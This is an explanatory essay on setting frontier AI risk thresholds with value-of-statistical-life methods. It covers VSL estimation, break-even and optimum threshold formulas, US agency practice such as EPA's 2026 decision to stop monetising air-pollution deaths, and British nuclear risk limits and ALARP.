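# Should frontier AI risk thresholds be set using value of statistical life methods?

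## What a value of statistical life and a risk threshold are

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death among them. Governments use it to judge safety measures, such as crash barriers or limits on arsenic in drinking water. Analysts estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, multiply that number by the VSL and compare the result with the measure's cost. This is a form of cost-benefit analysis, which compares all the gains and losses of a decision in money.

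A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which an activity must stop or add safeguards. Nuclear regulators and flood engineers have used such thresholds for decades. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, promised in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks, but neither they nor governments have agreed on how to choose the numbers. One obvious way to choose them is to use the value of statistical life (VSL), which puts deaths and economic benefits in the same unit. But agencies use the VSL for road crashes and air pollution, where each person's risk changes by a tiny amount, while the harms people fear from AI extend to human extinction.

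### Willingness to pay for a small reduction in risk

Suppose that a safety measure would lower the risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and that each of them would give up at most $130 to have it. That maximum is a person's willingness to pay. The VSL is willingness to pay divided by the change in risk:

VSL = $130 ÷ (1/100,000) = $13 million

Adding up over the group gives the same figure. If 100,000 people each pay $130 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they pay $13 million in total and prevent one expected death. "Expected" means on average, so the measure might prevent no deaths or three in any one year, and nobody can say afterwards who would have died without it.

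The figure is realistic for the United States. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $13.2 million for 2023, $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. Economists estimate such figures mainly from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs and from surveys.

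In practice, agencies work in the other direction, multiplying the number of deaths a rule is expected to prevent by the VSL, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes. This turns very small changes in risk into large sums. In 2011, the Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the example of a one-in-a-million fall in the average American's yearly risk of death. Across 310 million people, that makes 310 statistical lives, worth about $4 billion at $13 million each, or $13 a person.

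### Why the figure is not the price of a life

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency's public explanation of the method, states that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A VSL is a rate of exchange between money and risk, and economists measure it where risks are small. Here is what one person would have to pay if the rate of $13 million held for risks of every size:

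| Risk of death removed | Payment at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 million |
| Certain death | $13 million |

Most people could afford the payments in the top two rows, but few could afford those in the bottom two. Since nobody can pay more than they have, real willingness to pay falls further below the constant rate as the risk grows. EPA notes that its rules typically change a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, which is about where the payments in the table become hard to afford.

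Willingness to accept is the least that a person would take as compensation for bearing a risk. In standard theory, it is close to willingness to pay when the risk is 1 in 100,000. As the risk grows, it rises above the constant rate, while willingness to pay falls below it. For certain death, there may be no sum large enough, because a person's budget doesn't limit what they can ask for. For large risks, the rate therefore depends on whether people are paying to reduce the risk or being paid to bear it.

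The other part of the reason is that no one knows in advance who would die. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Thomas Schelling (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with coins for her, but they would hardly react to news that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would decline and slightly more patients would die. The VSL applies to the hospital case. As EPA (2024) explains in its guidelines for economic analysis, environmental policies slightly lower the risk of early death for many people, without assuring any individual of escaping it.

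Schelling, an economist, introduced the term in that essay. *Retrospectives* (Banzhaf, 2014), a history of the idea, credits him with the decisive shift from valuing lives to valuing risks. It adds that the shift was meant to avoid the moral dispute over pricing life but made it worse. EPA has proposed a plainer name, "value of mortality risk reduction", which would leave the economics unchanged, because the usual term suggests a forced choice between money and life.

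### Thresholds for risk and thresholds for capability

A risk threshold for AI might, to use invented numbers, bar a developer from releasing a model if the release adds more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills a million people. Applying the threshold requires an estimate of that probability. For an unprecedented event, the estimate depends on a series of judgements about who would misuse the model, how much it would help them and what would stop them.

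Developers have mostly preferred capability thresholds, which they use as stand-ins for risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a specified model ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Testers can check for an ability before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When a model comes near a capability threshold, the policies call for measures against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). They also set conditions for halting development if those measures fall short. But setting the threshold at one ability rather than a lesser one still involves a judgement, stated or unstated, about how much harm is likely and how much is tolerable.

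The public promises date from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies committed to being transparent and accountable about their plans for developing AI safely, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The British hosts also wanted to set a precedent for global safety standards, which they hoped would let countries benefit from the technology.

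*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, a company is not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. It should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government, and explain how it decided. The text contains no probability, no number of deaths and no method for arriving at either. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 2024).

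Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as a common unit for comparing companies' misuse thresholds. For cyberattacks, they measure harm in dollars and use the Department of Transportation's VSL to convert between dollars and deaths. For biological attacks, they count casualties directly to avoid adding "a contestable conversion parameter".

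### Three ways to use a VSL in a threshold

After converting deaths into dollars, an analyst still needs a rule for using the dollar figure to set a threshold. The analyst could use the figure to run a break-even test, to find an optimum, or to check whether further spending is worthwhile once risk is below a limit set for other reasons. People who argue about "using VSL" for AI may mean any of these, and the three uses lead to very different answers.

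**Break-even.** The break-even probability is the probability of a disaster at which its expected cost equals the benefit of the activity. The expected loss from an event is its probability times the average loss if it happens, an identity that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out for AI catastrophes. Let D be the number of deaths if disaster strikes and B the benefit of going ahead. The expected cost is then p × D × VSL. Setting that equal to B and solving for p gives

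p* = B / (D × VSL)

For example, if releasing a model is worth $13 billion and the disaster would kill one million people, p* is $13 billion ÷ $13 trillion, or 1 in 1,000.

B must be the benefit to society as a whole, not the developer's own revenue. The formula also assumes that society gets this benefit whether or not the disaster happens. If the disaster would wipe out the benefit too, the break-even point becomes B / (B + D × VSL). This hardly changes the result in this example, but it matters when the hoped-for benefits are as large as the losses. The choice of VSL has a modest effect on p*, which is about 1 in 770 with the $10 million VSL from EPA's teaching example and about 1 in 1,090 with the current Department of Transportation figure. Errors in B and D can matter more, because those estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

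Under the optimum rule, a developer keeps spending on safety until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of expected lives. A release can pass the break-even test and still be careless by this standard. Suppose the true probability in the example is 1 in 2,000, safely below p*, and $100 million of safeguards would halve it. The safeguards would remove $3.25 billion of expected loss, about thirty times their cost. For the same disaster, cutting the probability by one in a million is worth $13 million, so a developer should pay $5 million for that cut but not $40 million.

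The threshold is then whatever risk remains when the spending stops. If every further halving of the risk costs the same amount h, a little calculus puts the stopping point at

p = h / (0.69 × D × VSL)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With h at $100 million, spending stops at a risk of about 1 in 90,000, some ninety times stricter than the break-even point. The benefit B has dropped out, and the cost of safety has taken its place. If halving the risk cost $1 billion, the optimum would be about 1 in 9,000. So two developers facing the same possible disaster would get different thresholds, and the one with the more expensive safeguards would get the laxer one. An economist sees nothing odd in that. The people exposed to the risk may well object.

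**A check below a limit.** A regulator first sets a limit on risk that nobody may exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. The regulator has to justify this limit on grounds other than a VSL calculation, such as what is fair to the people exposed. The VSL only helps decide whether to reduce the risk further. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a developer has reached 1 in 200,000. A safeguard that halves the risk again is worth $32.5 million, so the developer should add it if it costs $20 million but may leave it out if it costs $100 million. A developer at 1 in 50,000 has to cut the risk or stop. An error in the VSL can therefore waste money or forgo some extra safety, but it cannot raise the limit.

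### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

All of these calculations assume conditions that hold fairly well for road safety and less well elsewhere. One condition is that each person's risk is small, because the rate at which people trade money for safety is estimated from small risks. A 1 in 10 chance of death is far outside the range that EPA describes. At that level, a constant VSL overstates what people could pay to avoid the risk and understates what they would demand to accept it.

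The analyst also needs at least rough probabilities. Road agencies can estimate them from decades of crash records. But if expert estimates of a disaster's probability range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a break-even point of 1 in 1,000 falls inside that range, and the analyst can't tell whether the risk exceeds it, however carefully they chose the VSL.

The VSL method works only when deaths are few relative to the population. If the 100,000 people in the first example faced a 1 in 100,000 chance that a single event would kill them all, instead of separate risks, the expected number of deaths would still be one, and the VSL would still value removing the risk at $13 million. Many people would think losing the whole community is worse than one death every year, but the calculation doesn't account for that. At the scale of the world, the figures no longer make sense as payments. Eight billion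 deaths at $13 million each come to $104 quadrillion, roughly 900 times what the world economy produces in a year. It is also questionable whether an American VSL suits people with a fraction of American incomes. People not yet born are given no value because they pay nothing in the calculation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that the expected-loss identity doesn't set an agreed value for humanity's future, so anyone who wants one has to choose openly which consequences count and for whom.

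The remaining condition is that the people who bear the risk consent to it or receive something for it. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has roughly done both. Cost-benefit analysis requires less. In EPA's account, a policy passes if those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, even if they never do. The agency accepts that this test ignores how gains and losses are distributed. For a pollution rule, other policies can compensate for some of the losses. Releasing a dangerous model could expose people in every country to a risk they never agreed to, and if the disaster killed gainers and losers alike, there would be no compensation afterwards, so any payment or consent would have to come beforehand.

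## How US agencies estimate and use the value of a statistical life

Most of the evidence behind American VSL figures comes from the wages paid for dangerous jobs, and surveys supply the rest.

### Estimating the value from wages

The raw material is a large set of records on individual workers, giving their pay, occupation, education, age and region. To each worker the economist attaches the death rate for that kind of job, usually as deaths per 100,000 workers a year, and then fits an equation of roughly this form:

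annual pay = a + b × (deaths per 100,000 workers) + effects of education, experience, region and so on

Economists call this a regression. The coefficient b is the extra pay that goes with one more death per 100,000, among workers who are alike in the other respects. Comparing jobs without those other terms would mislead, because people with better qualifications can get jobs that are both safer and better paid. Accountants, for example, earn more than loggers and are far less likely to die at work.

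Suppose b is $140, an invented but realistic figure. A worker in a job with 12 deaths per 100,000 workers a year then earns $1,400 a year more than a similar worker in a job with 2. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying that year, their employers pay them an extra $140 × 100,000 = $14 million in total, and on average one more worker dies, so the VSL is $14 million.

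Any error in b carries over to the VSL estimate. If the regression's standard error is $50, the usual 95% interval for b runs from about $42 to $238, and the interval for the VSL from about $4 million to $24 million. b may also include pay for things other than the risk of death. Dangerous jobs tend to cause more injuries as well as more deaths, and many are dirty or a long way from home. If $40 of the $140 compensates workers for nonfatal injuries, the VSL is $10 million.

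### Estimating the value from surveys

In a survey, the researcher describes a risk and asks people what they would pay to reduce it. In one common design, each person sees a single price and answers yes or no. Some people are told that a safer water supply would cost them $50 a year, others $100 or $200, and the researcher uses the share who say yes at each price to estimate the average amount people would pay. If the average is $90 for a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of death, the VSL is $9 million.

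Researchers can survey people whom wage data leave out, such as pensioners, and can ask about cancer or air pollution instead of accidents at work. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and their answers often vary too little with the size of the risk. Someone who would pay $90 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 should be willing to pay nearly $180 to remove a risk twice as large. If the average answer for the larger risk is $120, the VSL falls from $9 million to $6 million only because the researcher asked about a larger reduction.

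### The figures in use

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life started at $2.5 million in January 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Its *Treatment of the Value of Preventing Fatalities and Injuries* (2011) reports that newer research led the department to raise the value to $5.8 million in 2008. A comprehensive update in 2013 set the 2012 value at $9.1 million. Since then, the department has adjusted the value only for prices and real incomes, and it is now $14.2 million. Consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since 1993, so the value is now about two and a half times as high in real terms.

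The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes low, central and high values. For deaths prevented in 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives these as $6.6 million, $14.1 million and $21.5 million. HHS bases them on a research review it commissioned, which gave a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013. It adjusts the values each year for inflation and real earnings. It also projects them for future years, assuming that the VSL grows in step with earnings at about 1.1% a year, which takes the central value to $15.6 million by 2035.

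EPA's older figure comes from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) gives a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 prices, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million, and analysts are to update the value to the price level of each analysis. The estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. The 21 based on wages average $11.7 million and the five based on surveys average $6.2 million, so a different mix of methods would have noticeably changed the official value. EPA concedes that the studies are dated and "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income".

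| Agency | Central value | Published spread | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million (2025) | One value per year | Yearly, for prices and real incomes |
| HHS | $14.1 million (deaths in 2026, 2025 prices) | $6.6 million to $21.5 million | Yearly, for prices and real earnings |
| EPA | $10.7 million (2022 prices) | Standard deviation of $7.2 million | For prices, in each analysis |

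The agencies' central values for the same year are close. The Department of Transportation's 2022 value is $12.5 million, about 17% above EPA's, and its 2025 value is within 2% of HHS's. The range around each value is much wider than the gap between agencies. Using the high HHS value instead of the low one in the break-even formula reduces the acceptable probability of a disaster to about a third.

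### The 2014 rear-view camera rule

A federal rule on rear-view cameras illustrates how an agency uses the value of a statistical life, and how little that figure may constrain the decision. In 2008, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to improve drivers' view behind their vehicles. The law was named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father had accidentally reversed over him. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued the final rule in 2014.

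Reversing vehicles killed about 210 people a year, and the agency estimated that cameras would prevent 28% to 33% of these deaths, or 58 to 69 a year once every vehicle had one. Carmakers were already fitting cameras to many models and would have put them in most new vehicles by 2018 without a rule, so the agency counted only the benefits of the additional cameras the rule would require. It put a money value on the deaths and injuries prevented, at a time when the department's VSL was about $9 million, and discounted those that would be prevented years later. It weighed these benefits against the cost of a camera, which was about $45 for a car that already had a suitable screen and about $140 for a car that did not.

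The rule's costs came to roughly $550 million to $620 million a year and its monetised benefits to roughly $265 million to $400 million, so costs were well above benefits even on the most favourable figures. The agency adopted the rule anyway because Congress had ordered a standard and because, it argued, the calculation left out important considerations. Many of the victims were small children, and the driver was often a parent or grandparent who would have to live with what had happened.

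Most people would probably approve of that decision, but it means the cost-benefit test was one consideration among several, not a threshold. An AI regulator with the same freedom could stop a release that passed the test, or cite benefits that nobody had been able to value in dollars to allow one that failed.

### Criticisms of the estimates

Some economists think publication bias makes the published values much too high. If a regression shows dangerous jobs paying less, a researcher may assume it is a mistake and drop it or change the model, but an implausibly high VSL attracts less suspicion. Hristos Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles estimated in 2012 that correcting for this bias would cut the average wage-based value by 70% to 80%. A cut of that size would reduce a value of $14 million to about $3 million to $4 million.

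W. Kip Viscusi, the economist whose work agencies have relied on most, replied that the bias is much smaller in studies that use the federal census of fatal injuries at work, which has counted such deaths individually since 1992. Better data would therefore leave most of the figure intact. That defence doesn't apply to EPA's 26 estimates, because the studies all appeared before the census began. Other reviewers have tried to address the problem with far more studies. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* screens the literature and then pools it with a random-effects model, which allows the true value to differ between studies.

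Another criticism is that workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are. Suppose a job carries an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000, but workers believe the extra risk is half that and accept it for $700 a year. Economists would divide $700 by the true risk and get $7 million. Dividing by the risk the workers believe they are taking, 1 in 20,000, gives $14 million. If workers instead exaggerate the danger, the economists' estimate is too high. Economists who defend the method point out that workers in dangerous jobs quit more often, which suggests that they learn about hazards, and that surveys avoid the problem by telling people the risk. Neither reply addresses workers who know the danger but have no better offer. They may get little or no extra pay, which makes them look indifferent to the danger.

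US agencies use one VSL for people of all incomes, accepting that it departs from what each person would pay. Richer people will pay more for safety, and HHS assumes that a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by 10%. If agencies applied that assumption to differences between Americans today, they would value a death in a family on half the average income at about $7 million, and a rule that protected poor neighbourhoods would appear to do half as much good. EPA's science advisers supported raising the VSL as incomes grow over time, but not varying it with people's current incomes. EPA notes the concern that adjusting for personal characteristics implies giving some people less protection than others. Income differences between countries raise the same moral problem on a larger scale.

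In 2003, EPA used a lower value for people over 65 in its analysis of Clear Skies, a Bush administration proposal to cut power plant pollution. Critics attacked this as a "senior discount". Agencies have since avoided lower values for older people, according to the economists Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi, whom the Consumer Product Safety Commission quotes in the Federal Register (2026). The evidence offers little support for such a discount. EPA reports that many wage studies find that the VSL peaks around middle age, while others find no clear pattern and some find that it rises with age.

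Two decades later, in April 2024, the Commission adopted guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or $26 million, for use in sensitivity analysis. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The evidence came from a handful of surveys about deaths from illness, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, whereas the Commission regulates products. The VSL would also have dropped by half on a child's eighteenth birthday. The Commission also objected that doubling the value looked like a way to inflate benefits to justify rules it already wanted, and said it could openly give priority to children without changing the VSL. The highway agency had done that in 2014, when it used one value for every victim and gave the children's ages as a separate reason for the camera rule.

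The criticism of VSL most relevant to AI is that people choose some risks and have others imposed on them. A roofer can ask for more pay or change jobs, but a child breathing polluted air can do neither. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, new or catastrophic, and warns that applying a VSL from one category of risk to another may introduce bias. It finds no consensus on the direction or size of these effects, so it uses the standard figure and asks analysts to describe how the risk differs. This seems tolerable for air pollution, but a disaster caused by an AI model would differ from a workplace accident on all four of those features, and nobody has measured what the combined correction should be.

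### Laws that keep cost out of the standard

Presidents since the early 1980s have required or encouraged agencies to compare costs and benefits, and Executive Order 12866 requires a formal analysis for any rule with an economic impact of $100 million or more. But most environmental laws don't require the comparison, according to EPA, and some prohibit it.

The best-known prohibition on considering cost is in the Clean Air Act. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected industry groups' argument that EPA should have weighed the cost of its limits on ozone and fine particles. The Act requires EPA to choose limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and the Court held that this does not allow EPA to consider cost. States can consider cost later, when they decide which factories and vehicles must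 reduce their emissions. Nuclear regulators also use a VSL, but they likewise do not use it to set their basic requirements.

Even with cost excluded, choosing the limit still requires a policy judgment as well as science. Most expert reviews have found that the risk of death from fine particles rises linearly from low concentrations, with no detected safe level. On that evidence, only a limit of zero would remove the risk, and no industrial economy could meet it. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) explains that EPA sets the limit where it is most confident in the link between pollution and harm, and that the margin of safety is a policy decision. In 2024, EPA used this reasoning to lower the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

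EPA still calculated the costs and benefits of the 2024 limit. When it announced the limit, it projected up to 4,500 fewer early deaths and up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032. The VSL accounts for nearly all of that figure, since 4,500 deaths at about $10.7 million each come to $48 billion. Although the law gave the VSL no part in choosing the limit, EPA relied on it to persuade the public that the limit was worthwhile.

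### The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and its withdrawal

Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's guide to regulatory analysis. The 2003 edition cites academic estimates of the VSL from $1 million to $10 million without choosing one, and advises against varying the value by age, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It also covers how to discount future benefits and whether to count people abroad, which can affect the result more than the VSL does.

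The Biden administration replaced Circular A-4 with a new edition in November 2023. The new edition lowered the standard discount rate from 3% and 7% to 2% a year. It also gave agencies more room to count effects outside the United States and let them give extra weight to gains for people on low incomes. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the budget office to revoke the new edition and restore the old one (Federal Register, 2025). In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 text of the companion guide on discounting, with immediate effect.

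The discount rate alone makes a large difference to distant deaths. If the central HHS value keeps growing at its projected rate, it will be about $19.7 million in 2056. This is what preventing a death in that year would be worth today:

| Discount rate | Value today of preventing one death in 2056 |
|---|---|
| 2% (2023 edition) | $10.9 million |
| 3% (2003 edition) | $8.1 million |
| 7% (2003 edition) | $2.6 million |

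The VSL is the same in each row, but an analyst's answers for a danger thirty years away can still differ by a factor of four.

For an AI disaster that might come within a few years, how agencies count foreign deaths would matter more. Under the 2003 edition, agencies should focus on US citizens and residents and report effects elsewhere separately. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If a disaster killed the same share of people in every country, counting only American deaths would make the break-even probability about 24 times higher than counting all deaths.

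The same executive order required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to keep the total cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year, net of repeals, well below zero. This budget includes the costs of rules but not the deaths they prevent, so changing the VSL does not affect it.

### EPA's decision to stop monetising cleaner air

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in the analysis for a rule on gas turbines, part of a review that the Clean Air Act requires every eight years (Arnold & Porter, 2026). For decades, preventing deaths from these two pollutants had accounted for most of the monetised benefits of all federal regulation, according to Hubbell and Krupnick.

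In its economic analysis of the turbine rule, EPA (2026) gave uncertainty as its reason, arguing that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often published single figures where a range would have been more honest, and had used national averages for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution, although the effect of a ton depends on the weather, local chemistry and how many people live nearby. EPA added that benefits are harder to estimate when the air is cleaner, especially below the legal limit. It listed the valuation of deaths as a source of uncertainty, along with the medical evidence and the discount rate. It will still estimate emissions in tons, and intends to resume monetising health effects once it has enough confidence in the modelling.

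The turbine analysis is an example of such a document without those values. At a 3% discount rate, the rule costs the operators of some turbines $19.4 million and saves the operators of others $53 million to $106 million. EPA's yearly estimates through 2032 add up to somewhere between a 765-ton decrease and a 220-ton increase in emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both fine particles and ozone. A reader can tell that the industry gains overall, but not whether the public does.

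Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, reject each of EPA's arguments. Hubbell previously led the EPA team that developed its software for estimating the benefits of clean air. They point out that EPA had published confidence intervals and alternative assumptions for decades, with the support of repeated outside reviews. They add that costs are also uncertain, yet EPA still stated them in dollars in the turbine analysis and spent only six lines on their uncertainty. They argue that leaving out deaths biases the comparison towards rules that are too weak. They cite the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, which the same administration had restored a year earlier and under which agencies should report benefits along with their full range of uncertainty.

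Other critics made similar complaints. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), which introduces a series of expert essays in The Regulatory Review, described the decision as giving the health effects no monetary value. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the pulmonologist Mary Rice was worried about how the decision would affect people's health.

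EPA is right that single figures hide a lot of uncertainty. The official HHS range for the VSL spans a factor of three, and doubts about the medical evidence add to that. But reporting a range would avoid false precision, and EPA already knew how to produce one. When an analysis gives costs in dollars but leaves the column for deaths blank, people comparing the two will tend to treat the blank as zero.

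The sums at stake in other decisions are far larger. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell also co-wrote, estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits. EPA projected a net benefit from repealing the vehicle standards, but an analysis reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) found a net loss of $670 billion after correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting. The $780 billion and $670 billion estimates both come from critics and depend on contested forecasts. Still, disagreement over whether a life is worth $11 million or $14 million could not plausibly turn a net benefit into a loss that large.

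### How stable a VSL-based standard would be

The VSL itself barely changed during this period. HHS and the Department of Transportation both published their usual values in March 2026. EPA still recommended its own value in guidance last updated on 26 January, two weeks after the date that Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) gives for the turbine analysis. But agencies quickly changed how they used the VSL. The 2023 edition of Circular A-4 lasted less than fifteen months, and the doubled value for children lasted twenty-two.

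An AI threshold that depended on such guidance would be exposed to the same changes. In the earlier example, a model worth $13 billion could cause a disaster that kills a million people, and the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. A new administration could make the threshold much laxer by telling analysts to count only American deaths. It could also decide that the deaths were too uncertain to monetise. If analysts then entered no value for them, the expected loss would be zero and the model would pass at any probability of disaster.

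The argument from uncertainty would be much easier to make about AI than about air pollution. Researchers have studied fine particles for decades, in large populations with measured exposures and recorded deaths, but nobody has comparable data on pandemics or loss of control caused by AI. If the evidence on particles isn't good enough to put a dollar value on their harm, no estimate of an AI catastrophe would be good enough either, and a regulator who applied EPA's reasoning consistently could not set a VSL-based threshold.

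The limit on fine particles has proved harder to undo than EPA's practice of monetising health benefits. The journalist Steven Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the stricter 2024 standard in June 2026, and that another court in July ordered EPA to decide by February 2027 which areas meet it. A single case doesn't prove that limits always last longer than calculations, and EPA can revise this limit through a new rule. But it would have to defend the revision in court under a statute that requires the limit to be based only on protecting health, whereas it stopped monetising health benefits in a few pages of an economic analysis.

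Much of this difference comes from the legal status of the two instruments, and little of it from whether a VSL is involved. Congress could write a cost-benefit test for AI into law and specify the VSL, the discount rate and whose deaths count. An agency could not then drop the test by changing its guidance. The Safe Drinking Water Act does part of this. According to EPA, it is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal benefit-cost analysis.

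## Nuclear power: risk limits set before costs are weighed

Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States first decide how much risk a person living near a reactor may bear. They put a money value on deaths only after that, when they use the VSL to help decide whether more safety is worth the cost.

### The British limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk people should have to tolerate. HSE regulates workplace safety in Britain, and at that time it licensed reactors too. Its answer was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. The revised text has four levels:

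| Yearly risk of death | What it means | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | About the most that large groups, such as miners at the coal face, ordinarily accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for a member of the public, for any large plant | Ten times lower than for workers, and about the risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | Proposed at a later inquiry, and new designs could meet it |
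| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home |

None of these reasons involves money. HSE set its limits by comparison with risks that people already lived with. The choice of comparison is the weak point, because drivers benefit from driving and have some control over the danger, whereas a reactor's neighbours may have neither benefit nor control. HSE allowed for this by making the limit for the public ten times stricter than the limit for workers, but it gave no calculation for that factor. It also held that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

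HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the scheme to all industries and explains why cost-benefit analysis is not enough on its own. HSE bases the limit on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Cost-benefit analysis sets no such limit, because a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

A VSL would do little to restrain a nuclear operator, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reactor exposes 500 people living nearby to a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death, ten times the limit. On average, one of them would die every two years. At the £1 million VSL that HSE then used, those deaths would be valued at £500,000 a year. A large modern reactor generates about 12 terawatt hours a year, worth £600 million at £50 a megawatt hour. Cost-benefit analysis would still require the operator to buy any safety measure whose benefits exceeded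 its cost, but if no such measure remained, the reactor could keep running. Under the British scheme, it would have to shut unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it open.

HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, construction workers faced a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most decisions therefore concern risks between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, where the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

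### Gross disproportion

ALARP comes from a mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth.

The VSL is used here to price the deaths that a measure would prevent. In 1992 HSE took the Department of Transport's road safety figure of £660,000 and treated it as a minimum. By 2001 the figure was £1 million, and HSE doubled it for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. The inspector then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for this factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that go back to the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for workers,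 2 for members of the public at low risk, and 10 for members of the public at high risk.

Here is an example with invented risks. A plant exposes each of 2,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of fatal cancer, and a filter would halve it. The filter prevents

2,000 × (1/50,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.02 deaths a year

At £2 million for each cancer death, that is worth £40,000 a year. HSE discounts safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5%, so 40 years of this benefit are worth about £1.2 million today. The most that the operator would have to spend depends on the factor:

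| Disproportion factor | Most the operator must spend |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £1.2 million |
| 2 (low risk to the public) | £2.4 million |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | £12 million |

A £2 million filter fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator must fit it even at the lower factor. If the filter costs £5 million, the operator's duty to fit it depends on whether inspectors count a 1 in 50,000 risk as low or high.

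A factor of ten has the same effect as a VSL of £20 million for each cancer death. This partly corrects a fault in the constant VSL, which understates what people would demand for bearing a large risk. The factor also lets inspectors take account of big accidents. Under HSE's legal guidance, quoted in its *COMAH Safety Reports*, the judgement of gross disproportion should reflect many people dying at once.

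In practice, cost-benefit analysis decides few cases. HSE does not accept it as the only argument for leaving out a safety measure, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. In 1992, HSE's nuclear inspectors reported that they had found only limited use for it in judging reactor designs, mainly because nobody could estimate the probability and consequences of rare, severe accidents accurately enough.

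### The dispute over going too far

The opposite complaint, that ALARP forces operators to spend too much, has recently gained support in Britain. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that regulators and operators applying ALARP had come to target ever smaller risks regardless of cost.

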